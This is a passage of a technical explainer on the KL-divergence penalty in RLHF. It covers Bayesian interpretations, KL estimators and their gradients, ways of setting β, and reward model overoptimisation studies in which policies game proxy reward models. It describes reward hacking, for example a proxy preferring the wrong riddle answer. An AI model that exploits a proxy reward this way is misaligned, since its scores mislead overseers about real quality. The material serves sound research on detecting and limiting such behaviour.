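Korbak found this plausible, but answered that clipping and early stopping are implicit KL penalties, so the result still counts as updating a prior. This stretches the theorem, because clipping only limits how fast the model drifts. The model stays near its starting point because training is stopped, and no formula for π* gives the distribution at that moment. "Updating a prior" then only loosely describes a small change, and it predicts much less than the exact result.

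The Bayesian argument may not carry over to agents that act over many steps, such as a model that queries a search engine or talks with a person during training. When asked about this, Korbak answered that such a policy is a collection of distributions, one for each situation, and that each might collapse to a single best action. Korbak conceded that this is arguably what one wants from a decision-maker, and that staying close to the original distribution may be useful there only as a means to something else. Closeness might be valuable in itself for a system that answers questions from human knowledge. On this account, the two sides disagree partly because they have different systems in mind.

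Besides the over-optimism about chance events that Levine describes, the inference view has a known weakness in sequential problems where an action with a poor immediate return may teach the agent something useful for later. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* shows that the popular approximation of reinforcement learning as inference can do badly on even very basic problems of this kind. A small modification restores provably good performance, so the fault lies in the approximation rather than in probabilistic reasoning itself. This difficulty mostly doesn't arise when a fixed reward model immediately scores a chatbot's single response.

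### Why reward might grow with the square root of KL

Korbak and colleagues name one regularity that their account does not explain. Bai and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant to be helpful and harmless, and found that throughout training the average reward was roughly linear in the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. A short calculation shows that the target distributions also follow this pattern if rewards are Gaussian.

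Take one prompt, and suppose that the rewards of the reference model's responses have a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The target multiplies the density at each reward by exp(r/β). Completing the square in the exponent gives

−(r − μ)²/(2σ²) + r/β = −(r − μ − σ²/β)²/(2σ²) + constant.

The rewards of the target's responses are therefore also normal, with the same standard deviation and a mean that is higher by σ²/β. For the divergence, the log of π*/π_ref is r/β − log Z, and for a normal distribution log Z = μ/β + σ²/(2β²). Averaging over the target's responses gives

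KL(π* ‖ π_ref) = (μ + σ²/β)/β − μ/β − σ²/(2β²) = σ²/(2β²).

Taking the square root of twice this divergence gives σ/β, so

gain in reward = σ²/β = σ√(2 KL).

Halving β doubles the gain and quadruples the divergence. With σ = 1, the numbers are:

| β | Gain in reward | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 12.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 50 |

The formula still holds for a set of prompts if σ is the root mean square of the per-prompt standard deviations. This σ excludes differences in average reward between prompts, because changing the policy does not change the prompts.

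The last row is close to a real case, the news summaries of Ziegler and colleagues. If their rewards had been Gaussian for each prompt, with nearly all the variation within prompts, the optimum would have been about 50 nats from the reference, with an average reward ten standard deviations above the starting mean. A normal variable exceeds its mean by that much about once in 10²³ draws, so no practical sample from the reference could show whether the scores remain Gaussian that far out. Any reward with an upper limit must eventually fall below the line. Near the reference, the square-root law holds approximately for almost any reward whose extreme values are rare enough, so a straight line early in training is weak evidence about the shape of the distribution.

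The calculation also compares the optimal policies for different values of β, whereas Bai and colleagues measured successive policies during a training run. The two would coincide under an idealised form of training, natural gradient ascent on a fully flexible policy. This method measures the size of each step by how much the distribution changes, not how much the weights change. It passes through the optimal policies for steadily smaller values of β until it approaches the optimum for the β used in training. Ordinary gradient ascent does not follow this path, as the example with two good responses shows, and PPO is not guaranteed to.

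For training runs, the formula is better used as an upper bound. If rewards are Gaussian, no policy at a given KL divergence can gain more than σ√(2 KL) in reward. If a run's reward rises linearly with √KL but at a lower slope than this bound, some of its divergence comes from changes that the reward model does not score. This applies only to the proxy reward, and the true reward may already be falling.

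### When the reward itself is uncertain

Korbak also remarked, when discussing the prior, that a Bayesian should not trust a reward model blindly. Hahami and colleagues show that a fuller Bayesian treatment, which includes uncertainty about the reward, makes the policy less cautious, though one might expect the reverse.

They replace the single score with a distribution of possible rewards for each response, which could come from several reward models that disagree. Bayes' rule then requires averaging the likelihood exp(r/β) over that distribution. The result is equivalent to using an ordinary reward of

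r̃ = β log E[exp(r/β)],

where the expectation runs over the possible rewards. Jensen's inequality makes r̃ at least as large as the mean reward. If the possible rewards are Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation s, r̃ equals m + s²/(2β), so the less we know about a response, the higher it scores.

Reading β as repeated evidence explains why. Suppose one text is certain to satisfy 70% of readers, while another has equal chances of satisfying 90% or 50%. A single reader is equally likely to approve of either text. But the chance that ten readers all approve is 17.5% for the uncertain text and 2.8% for the reliable one, because ten approvals are much more likely if the uncertain text turns out to satisfy 90% of readers. At β = 0.1, the target favours the uncertain text by the same factor of about six.

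This preference is unfortunate when the uncertainty comes from text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, which is where reward hacking is most likely. To penalise uncertainty instead, Hahami and colleagues use robust optimisation. An adversary picks the least favourable distribution of rewards, with a penalty of β for each nat of KL divergence from the original distribution. The effective reward is then −β log E[exp(−r/β)], or m − s²/(2β) in the Gaussian case.

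Suppose one response has a known reward of 1, and another has an uncertain reward with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. At β = 0.1, the Bayesian version scores the uncertain response at 1.75, above the known response, while the robust version scores it at −0.75. A designer could also average the penalised objective over the possible rewards. Reward enters that objective linearly, so only its mean matters and the uncertain response scores 0.5. All three procedures use the same reference policy and the same beliefs about the reward, so the Bayesian form of the objective does not by itself determine how a designer should treat uncertainty about the reward.

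Hahami and colleagues present theory but no experiments. For simplicity, they use one β for both the penalty and the adversary, though they say the two need not be equal. The correction also requires a good estimate of the variance, which is hard to get from a handful of reward models. With five, the relative error is about 71%. At small β, the Gaussian formula can give a response a lower score than any of the reward models gave it.

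## Computing the penalty and setting its strength

The formula for the target distribution assumes that training can follow the gradient of KL(π ‖ π_ref). In practice, a training program estimates the divergence from sampled responses, uses the estimate to compute a change in the model's weights, and scales that change by β. The second step is easy to get wrong, and a run can log accurate KL values even when its penalty has no effect.

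### Estimating KL from samples

The exact KL divergence is a sum over every possible response. GPT-2 chooses each token from a vocabulary of 50,257, so there are about 10¹¹³ possible story continuations even at the 24-token length used by Ziegler and colleagues. Training programs therefore estimate the divergence by averaging over a sample of responses.

A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, and the log ratio splits into a sum:

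log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] = Σ_t log[π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t)].

Here y_t is the token at position t, and y_<t is everything the policy wrote before it. *Regularization*, a chapter of Lambert's RLHF textbook, gives the procedure in code. The policy generates a response, and the program adds up the log-probabilities that each model assigns to its tokens, then subtracts the reference model's total from the policy's. The result for a single response is noisy, but the average over many responses approaches the KL divergence.

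The log ratio is one of three estimators that Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared. Write u for π_ref/π, the reference's probability for the sampled token divided by the policy's. Then

K1 = −log u,  K2 = ½(log u)²,  K3 = u − 1 − log u.

In the two-token example from the background section, the policy's probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the reference's are both 0.5, and the true divergence is 0.193 nats. For the first token, u is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, so K1 is 0.470 and K3 is 0.625 − 1 + 0.470 = 0.095. For the second, u is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so K1 is −0.916 and K3 is 2.5 − 1 − 0.916 = 0.584.

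| Estimator | First token (80% of samples) | Second token (20% of samples) | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 | 0.555 |
| K2 | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.172 | 0.124 |
| K3 | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 | 0.195 |

K1 and K3 are both unbiased, meaning that they average to the true KL divergence. K1 is negative for a fifth of the samples, although KL divergence is never negative. K3 adds u − 1 to K1, which reduces noise without changing the average because u averages exactly 1 over the policy's samples (0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 2.5). Like KL divergence, K2 is never negative, but its average here is 11% too low.

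K3's advantage over K1 is largest when the two distributions are close. For two normal distributions 0.005 nats apart, Schulman found that K1's standard deviation was 20 times the true divergence, while K3's was 1.42 times. At 0.5 nats, K1's was 2 times the true divergence and K3's was 1.7 times, and K2 was off by 25%.

K3 can also be much noisier than K1. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) point out in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that its variance can be unbounded, because u has no upper limit. The earlier policy, with probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, is 0.685 nats from the 50–50 reference. K3 is 0.19 for the common token and 493 for the rare one, so 72% of its average comes from a token that appears once in a thousand samples. A batch of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of not containing the rare token, in which case K3 averages 0.19 and K1 averages 0.69.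 K3 can therefore badly understate the drift of a policy that has almost stopped producing a token the reference still produces.

Amini and colleagues suggest computing the KL exactly at each position. The models already output a probability for every next token, so the log ratio can be averaged over the whole vocabulary instead of taken from the sampled token alone. In the two-token example, this gives 0.193 every time. For full responses, some randomness remains because the policy still samples the text before each position, but the variance is never higher than K1's. When they trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, the corresponding gradient made runs more consistent and more often produced models with the best reward for their KL.

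### In the reward or in the loss

The KL estimate can go in either the reward or the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The early RLHF papers put it in the reward and treated the penalised score as a fixed number. The other method is to add β times the estimate to the loss and differentiate it with respect to the weights. GRPO, which scores each response relative to others for the same prompt, popularised this second method, with K3 as the estimator.

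Both placements look as if they should reduce the KL divergence. But the divergence is an average over the policy's own samples, so a change in the weights affects it in two ways. It changes the value of the estimate for each sample, and it changes how often each sample occurs. For an unbiased estimator k, the product rule gives

∇KL = E[∇k] + E[k ∇log π].

Automatic differentiation does not differentiate through the sampling step, so putting a KL estimate k in the loss contributes only E[∇k] to the gradient. Putting k in the reward instead contributes only E[k ∇log π]. Either term alone may be the wrong gradient, even though k is an unbiased estimate of the KL.

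K1 in the loss does not act as a penalty at any β, because its expected gradient is zero. The reference is fixed, so ∇K1 equals ∇log π. The average of ∇log π over the policy's samples is the gradient of the sum of all probabilities, and that gradient is zero because the sum is always 1. K1 in the reward gives the full KL gradient.

The gradients below, from the two-token example, show how much the configurations differ. They are taken with respect to the log-odds of the first token, and a positive value means that training lowers that token's probability, back towards the reference. The correct gradient is 0.222.

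| Estimator | Expected gradient, in the reward | Expected gradient, in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | 0.222 | 0 |
| K2 | −0.049 | 0.222 |
| K3 | −0.078 | 0.300 |

Using K3 in the reward pushes the policy in the wrong direction. It deducts 0.584 from the second token and only 0.095 from the first, so training moves probability towards the first token, which the policy already overproduces. This effect can reinforce itself. When the policy's probability for the second token has fallen to 0.001, sampling that token deducts 493β from the reward, or 49 points at β = 0.1, and training lowers its probability further.

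Unlike K3, K2 gives a biased estimate of the KL divergence but the correct gradient when used in the loss. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) classifies all three estimators the same way.

*On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) identified these biases at about the same time. Tang and Munos show that putting K3 in the loss gives the gradient of the forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π). They call the resulting penalty incidental because it comes entirely from the u − 1 term that K3 adds to reduce noise. Doubling that term would double the penalty but leave the estimate unbiased.

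Forward KL also has a different target. For a single choice, the optimum is proportional to π_ref(y)/(λ − r(y)), where λ depends on β, while the usual target is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β). In the earlier example, three responses have reference probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1, the usual target gives the third response 6%, and the forward-KL target gives it 47%. At β = 0.1, the usual target gives the first response less than one chance in a million, and the forward-KL target gives it 4.5%. A β tuned for one penalty is therefore of little use in choosing β for the other.

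The difference matters more when the policy is far from the reference model. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems at β = 0.001, and K3 in the loss and the correct gradient produced similar curves of reward against KL. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL between them, which was large at the start. The correct gradient steadily reduced the KL, while K3 in the loss reduced it only slightly.

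An early token affects which tokens come later, and therefore how much KL the rest of the response adds. A separate KL loss at each position leaves out this effect, even if each token's own gradient is correct. K1 in the reward can account for it, provided the algorithm credits each token with later penalties as well as its own. In the imitation experiment, gradients that included later tokens reduced KL faster than the best token-by-token version. So *EMA Policy Gradient*'s equation for K2 is correct at each position, but K2 in the loss is not fully equivalent to K1 in the reward over a long response.

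The samples may also come from an out-of-date policy, because PPO and GRPO often make several updates on one batch. Zhang and colleagues point out that GRPO's KL term lacks the weight needed to correct for this. Multiplying each token's K3 by π/π_old, the ratio that PPO clips, corrects the average. It also corrects the gradient at each position, because the weight depends on π, so differentiating it adds the missing term. In the two-token example, the corrected gradient is −0.078 + 0.300 = 0.222.

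Some programs also clip the log ratio so that rare, extreme responses do not destabilise training. Tang, Chen and He (2026) show in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* that clipping reduces sampling noise but creates a mismatch with the intended penalty that more data cannot remove. With a limit of 10, a response with a log ratio of 50 receives the same penalty as one with a log ratio of 10, so the responses that have drifted furthest receive the smallest penalty relative to their drift.

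### Which configurations work in training

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison in *A Comedy of Estimators*, which they have since revised. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems, with a program checking the answers. They put K1 or K3 in either the reward or the loss, tried β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, and always generated responses with the current policy.

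| Configuration | Expected gradient | Result in training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| K3 in the loss | Biased, towards forward KL | Stable |

K1 in the loss has a gradient that is zero on average, so it should behave like training with no penalty, and some of the stable runs did. It still adds noise, which grows with β. Llama became unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen remained stable at 0.05 and became unstable at 1, but the paper gives conflicting accounts of the values in between.

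Shah and colleagues then compared the two stable configurations on mathematics tests and on college-level physics, chemistry and biology questions. K1 in the reward was more accurate than K3 in the loss for both models, but the pattern differed. These are relative improvements, not percentage points:

| Model | Mathematics (in domain) | Science (out of domain) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, β = 0.05 | 6.2% | 19.1% |
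| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, describes the advantage of using K1 in the reward as large outside the training domain. That is true of Qwen but not of Llama, which gained more in mathematics.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the correct gradient. Accuracy fell as β rose, so any configuration that restrains the policy less at the same β would have an advantage. Shah and colleagues found that the forward KL from the reference stayed lower with K3 in the loss, which suggests that this setup restrained the policy more, at least by that measure. A comparison at equal KL, like the one by Tang and Munos, would separate the effect of the correct gradient from that of weaker restraint.

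Another experiment used K3 in both the reward and the loss, which gives the correct gradient. At β = 0.1, this version beat K3 in the loss alone and did best on the science questions, while K1 in the reward did best on mathematics. The result fits the view that the gradient matters more than the estimator, although adding K3 to the reward also changes the strength of the penalty.

The penalty was more clearly useful in asynchronous training, where the program keeps generating responses while the weights change, so the policy learns from responses produced by versions several updates old. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a total, with β = 0.005 and delay settings of 5, 10 and 20. Training was unstable without a penalty, with K1 in the loss, and with K3 in the reward. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss both stabilised it.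 The same two configurations also worked for Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics at a delay setting of 10. All four configurations have biased gradients when the samples are old, so this empirical result does not follow from the theory.

Putting K1 in the reward is still the best default. It aims for the usual target, was stable in all these settings, and takes no more computation than the alternatives. The veRL and SkyRL libraries each require two options to be set, one for the placement and one for the estimator. In OpenRLHF, the user selects K1 and leaves the KL-loss option off. Defaults vary, and Lambert notes that the open-instruct library applies its β of 0.05 in the loss. *What Broke & Why* advises researchers to report both the estimator and its placement, since "GRPO with β = 0.05" can describe several different penalties.

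Comparing two short runs with very different β values can also show whether the penalty is working. Their KL curves should differ clearly, and if they don't, the penalty is probably not affecting the weights. A single run's KL curve may look normal even if the penalty does nothing, because K1's value is correct even when its gradient is zero.

### Choosing a fixed β

Most projects now keep β fixed during training. Values between 0.01 and 0.1 are typical for training on human preferences. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for news summaries and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. Values are often lower in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks the answer instead of a reward model scoring it. Tang and Munos used 0.001, and some projects set β to zero.

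One probable reason for the lower values is that the total penalty grows with the length of the response. If a policy drifts by 0.02 nats per token, the total over a 500-token answer is 10 nats, which subtracts half a point of reward at β = 0.05. Over 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the total is 200 nats, which subtracts 10 points, while a correct answer may earn only 1.

The closed form of the target gives a rough upper limit for β in RLVR. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the target multiplies the reference's odds of success by exp(1/β). Suppose the reference model solves a problem with probability p:

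| β | Target's success rate, p = 10% | Target's success rate, p = one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | <0.001% |
| 0.1 | >99.9% | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | >99.9% | 99.8% |

The target solves the problem half the time when β is 1/ln((1 − p)/p), or about 0.07 for the one-in-a-million problem. With a larger β, even a perfectly trained model solves that problem less than half the time. The earlier example of exploits a million times rarer than good answers gave the same threshold, so a β small enough for the model to learn very rare solutions also lets it learn equally rare ways to cheat.

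These figures assume that β multiplies the KL of the whole response. If a program instead subtracts β times the average KL per token from the response's reward, a β of 0.05 on a 500-token response has the same effect as a β of 0.0001 on the summed KL. Anyone copying a β from another project needs to know which convention that project used and the scale of its rewards.

### Adjusting β to reach a KL target

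Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a KL target and let a controller adjust β after each measurement:

e_t = clip((KL_t − KL_target) / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2),

β_{t+1} = β_t (1 + K_β e_t), with K_β = 0.1.

The error e_t is the measured KL's relative distance from the target, clipped to 20% in either direction. Suppose the target is 6 nats, the measured KL is 9 and β is 0.100. The relative error is 0.5, which the clip reduces to 0.2, so the new β is 0.100 × (1 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.102. If the measured KL were 6.6 nats, the error would be 0.1 and the new β 0.101.

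No update can change β by more than 2%, so doubling it takes at least 35 updates. This limits the effect of a single noisy measurement, but it also makes the controller slow to respond when the policy drifts quickly. The story-continuation runs had nearly 2,000 batches, enough for β to double many times.

The controller makes runs comparable in KL, but training then determines β, and therefore the trade-off between reward and drift. If the target is too loose, β falls until the policy's KL reaches it, whether or not the extra drift improves the responses. The controller also depends on the penalty being able to reduce KL. With K1 in the loss, a KL above the target would make the controller keep raising β, which would only add noise.

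Lambert describes a return to small fixed values since then. TRL, a widely used library, once included the adaptive controller but later removed it.

A simpler way to use a KL target is to stop training when the policy reaches it, or to pick a saved checkpoint at that KL, though the resulting policy may differ from the one a penalty would produce at the same KL. Two policies that are both 10 nats from the reference may also have gained very different amounts of reward. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best possible reward at each KL for a small model with a sentiment classifier as its reward. After two million training samples, their policies were still well below this estimate, and longer training closed most of the gap.

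### Reading a KL figure and logging the rest

A KL value is hard to interpret without the response length and the unit. Ten nats over 500 tokens is 0.02 nats per token, about the same as shifting a 50–50 choice between two tokens to 60–40 at every position. Ziegler and colleagues allowed 10 nats for happy story continuations of only 24 tokens, which is 0.42 nats per token, or a shift from 50–50 to about 92–8. A program that uses base-2 logarithms would report 10 nats as 14.4 bits.

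The average per token can also hide where the drift occurs. A policy could accumulate all 10 nats in its first few words, for instance by always opening with a phrase that the reference rarely used, and then write exactly as the reference would. Another policy could accumulate the same 10 nats by changing every sentence slightly. Both average 0.02 nats per token over 500 tokens, but a reader would probably notice only the first.

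For these reasons, a run should log at least the following:

| Quantity | What a change can indicate |
|---|---|
| KL per response, in nats | Total drift, and the amount that β multiplies |
| KL per token | Drift with the effect of length removed |
| Entropy of the policy | A fall means more predictable token choices, which KL alone may not reveal |
| Response length | Longer responses accumulate more KL at the same drift per token |
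| Proxy reward, without the penalty | Whether the extra drift is still buying reward |
| An independent quality check | Whether the higher proxy reward reflects better responses |

K1 or the exact per-token calculation is safer to log, because K3 can miss tokens that the policy has almost stopped producing. All of these quantities are worth logging even when β is zero. Lambert shows such a run with a 7-billion-parameter model, in which the reward climbed while the KL rose and then fluctuated, and describes the pattern as healthy. A very large KL usually means a bug or a broken model.

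If a run replaces its reference policy partway through, the logged KL drops to zero even though the model has not moved back toward the original. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k rounds of training, each run to its optimum from a new reference, have the same target as a single round with β/k. The run should therefore also keep logging the KL from the original model.

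The proxy reward alone is not enough to judge a setting of β, so the quality check has to use something that training does not optimise, such as human comparisons of responses from several checkpoints or a separate reward model trained on different data. If the proxy reward and the KL are both rising but independent ratings have stopped improving, more optimisation will probably do harm.

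## Testing whether the penalty limits reward hacking

A KL penalty could limit reward hacking in two ways. It could change what the policy learns, so that it gains more true reward per nat of KL divergence from the reference model, or it could stop the policy from drifting far enough for the true reward to fall. Developers can get the second benefit without a penalty by stopping training early. Researchers can tell these effects apart only by measuring the true reward at many points in training, and collecting enough human judgements for that is very expensive.

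### A gold model in place of people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labelers with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from the InstructGPT project. The gold model scored 100,000 pairs of responses, and the higher-scoring response in each pair counted as preferred. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels to serve as proxies. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores. The policy was usually a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning.

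They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO, with the KL penalty set to zero in all but one set of experiments. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the unchanged initial policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a 12-million-parameter proxy picked these answers:

| Responses drawn | Answer kept | Proxy score | Gold score |
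|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rambling passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The answer that the proxy scored highest was right with ten draws but wrong with a hundred. Results on single questions are erratic, as the pothole's high gold score shows, so the main results average over many prompts.

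### The KL divergence of best-of-n

Best-of-n involves no training, but it does produce a new distribution over responses, and that distribution has a KL divergence from the initial policy. Suppose we rank all possible responses by proxy score, and let u be the share of the initial policy's probability that lies below a given response. For a single draw, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, u has density nuⁿ⁻¹, which is also the ratio between the new and old probabilities of a response. The divergence is the average log of this ratio over the winning responses. Since log u averages −1/n for a winner,

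KL = log n + (n − 1)(−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

With 16 draws, this gives 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.83 nats. A thousand draws give 5.9 nats and 60,000 give 10.0, so each further nat requires nearly three times as many draws.

The derivation assumes that no two responses tie and that each one is individually rare. Long responses usually meet the second condition, but short ones may not. If the initial policy has only two possible responses, each with probability 0.5, best-of-n can at most double the probability of one of them, so its KL can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 5.9 for a thousand draws. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an upper bound on the KL, the average of log[(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)/p], where p is the initial policy's probability of the winning response. In the two-response case this comes to about 0.69. For very rare responses it approaches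 log n, which is too high by (n − 1)/n, so the simple formula is more accurate there.

### Where the gold score peaks

The proxy score kept rising with more optimisation, while the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas in d = √KL fit the gold score well, if the initial policy's score counts as zero:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b log d).

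The coefficients a and b, which the paper calls α and β, depend on the reward model and have nothing to do with the penalty coefficient. Roughly, a measures how fast the gold score rises at first and b how quickly the gains run out. Setting the slope to zero gives the peak. For best-of-n it lies at d = a/(2b), with a gold score of a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning it lies where log d = a/b − 1, with a gold score of b times d. Some made-up coefficients show how differently the curves behave:

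| Method | a | b | KL at the peak | Gold score at the peak | KL where the whole gain is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.25 | 4 nats | 1.00 | 16 nats |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.40 | 20 nats | 1.79 | 148 nats |

Whatever the coefficients, best-of-n loses its whole gain at 4 times the KL where that gain peaks, and reinforcement learning loses its gain at e² (about 7.4) times its own peak KL. The reinforcement learning peak is also very sensitive to b. Lowering b from 0.40 to 0.35 moves the peak from 20 nats to 41, so a KL budget that suited one reward model may be badly wrong for another.

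Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with up to 1,000 draws, and it then predicted the results of an experiment with up to 60,000 draws well. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxies did better. In reinforcement learning, the coefficient b fell smoothly as the proxy grew, while a single value of the coefficient a fitted every proxy size, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, but only beyond about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Policy size had little effect on the KL at which the gold score peaked, though the 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score and gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one.

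Gao and colleagues think the fall in gold score comes mostly from responses unlike the ones the proxy learned from. Ordinary random error in the proxy would shrink the gains but not reverse them. If they are right, retraining the proxy on fresh labels should help. Under their formula, retraining it k times, at equal steps along the same total distance d, would add b·d·log k to the final gold score, provided that the coefficients stay constant and the distances add up. They did not test this prediction.

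### What the penalty changed

Gao and colleagues trained with several penalty strengths, using a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given KL, the penalised policies had higher proxy scores than the unpenalised one, but the same gold score.

The rise in the proxy score makes sense because the penalty discourages drift that earns no reward, so more of the remaining drift goes towards raising the proxy. But the gold score did not change, so if the proxy score is the gold score plus an error, all of the extra reward was error. The penalised policies had exploited the proxy more than unpenalised policies at the same distance from the initial policy.

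The penalty also made runs level off at a lower KL, so Gao and colleagues describe it as equivalent to early stopping. On the made-up curve above, β only determines where a run ends. The gold score is 1.52 if the penalty holds the policy at 5 nats, 1.79 if it holds it at 20, and 1.40 if it lets the policy reach 60. An unpenalised run passes through all three points, so saving checkpoints along the way would recover the best of them.

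The paper warns that this result "could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters", the settings of the training algorithm. In the discussion under a forum post by Gao, the researchers added that they had seen the same behaviour in other environments, but that other settings had not always produced it. They were less confident in this result than in their others. They had judged the penalty equivalent to early stopping because the curves overlapped, and had not measured how similar a penalised policy was to an early-stopped one at the same KL.

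One commenter pointed out that policies trained with and without the penalty must differ, since the proxy scores them differently. The guess in reply was that a penalised run takes many more steps to reach a given KL, and those extra steps may exploit the proxy further. The commenter also argued that the equivalence in gold score must break down for a very good proxy, because if the proxy nearly matches the gold model, anything that raises the proxy score at a given KL must raise the gold score too.

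A newer experiment with a larger policy also found no benefit from the penalty. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter judge on scores from a gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, and used the smaller judge to train Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO. The gold judge's scores showed similar reward hacking at all five penalty coefficients tested (0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1).

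A β of 0.1 may be weaker in this setup than it looks. The original form of GRPO divides each reward by the standard deviation of the rewards for all responses to the same prompt, which has the same effect as multiplying β by that standard deviation. If the standard deviation is about 0.2, a β of 0.1 restrains the policy only as much as a β of 0.02 would with the raw scores. The penalty weakens further as the policy's responses, and therefore their scores, become more alike.

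### Why equal KL does not mean equal optimisation

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, and it also overoptimised at a higher KL. Best-of-n picks from n responses sampled from the initial policy, so its KL grows only with the log of n. Each reinforcement learning step updates the policy from the previous step, and without a penalty the KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

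A KL limit of 10 nats would therefore be high for best-of-n and might be fairly low for PPO. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL should not be used to compare how hard different methods optimise. Some changes to a policy, such as swapping one harmless phrase for another, add KL without affecting either score. A small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL.

Plotting the gold score against the proxy score made reinforcement learning and best-of-n look much more alike. At first, reinforcement learning had a higher proxy score than best-of-n at the same gold score, but its gold score peaked higher.

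### The same decline without a reward model

Some methods skip the reward model. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which starts from the formula for the target distribution. Solving that formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z.

DPO puts this expression into the usual loss for training a reward model. Z cancels because the loss depends only on the difference between two rewards. The policy can then learn directly from pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and β carries over from the penalised objective.

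In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use differently shaped losses. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

The win rate rose with KL and then fell for all three methods. Runs with a loose KL constraint often did best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. Overoptimisation was worst in the smallest model. The largest showed little or none with IPO, which also kept KL lower at the same β. Gao's reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in √KL, the form of Gao's best-of-n formula, fitted about as well, so these data are not evidence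 for one formula over the other.

A small example based on one in the paper shows how a policy trained with DPO can drift from the reference despite β. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with reference probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. The dataset contains only two comparisons, one preferring the first response to the second and one the reverse. The loss is lowest when the policy gives those two responses equal probability, whatever probability it gives the third. The reference policy meets this condition, but so does a policy with probabilities of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90, which has a KL divergence of 1.76 nats from the reference and mostly gives a response that nobody rated. DPO never samples from the policy during training, so it does not measure this drift or penalise it directly. Rafailov and colleagues also saw probability move to sequences outside the data when they trained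 small networks on a toy problem.

### Moving the reference and flattening the reward

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues looked for ways to keep the policy where the proxy is accurate, rather than just close to where it started. They suggest that reward hacking often exploits sharp peaks in the proxy. Two nearly identical responses should have similar true rewards, so a large difference between their proxy scores is a sign of error. A policy on a broad plateau of high reward is less likely to depend on such errors.

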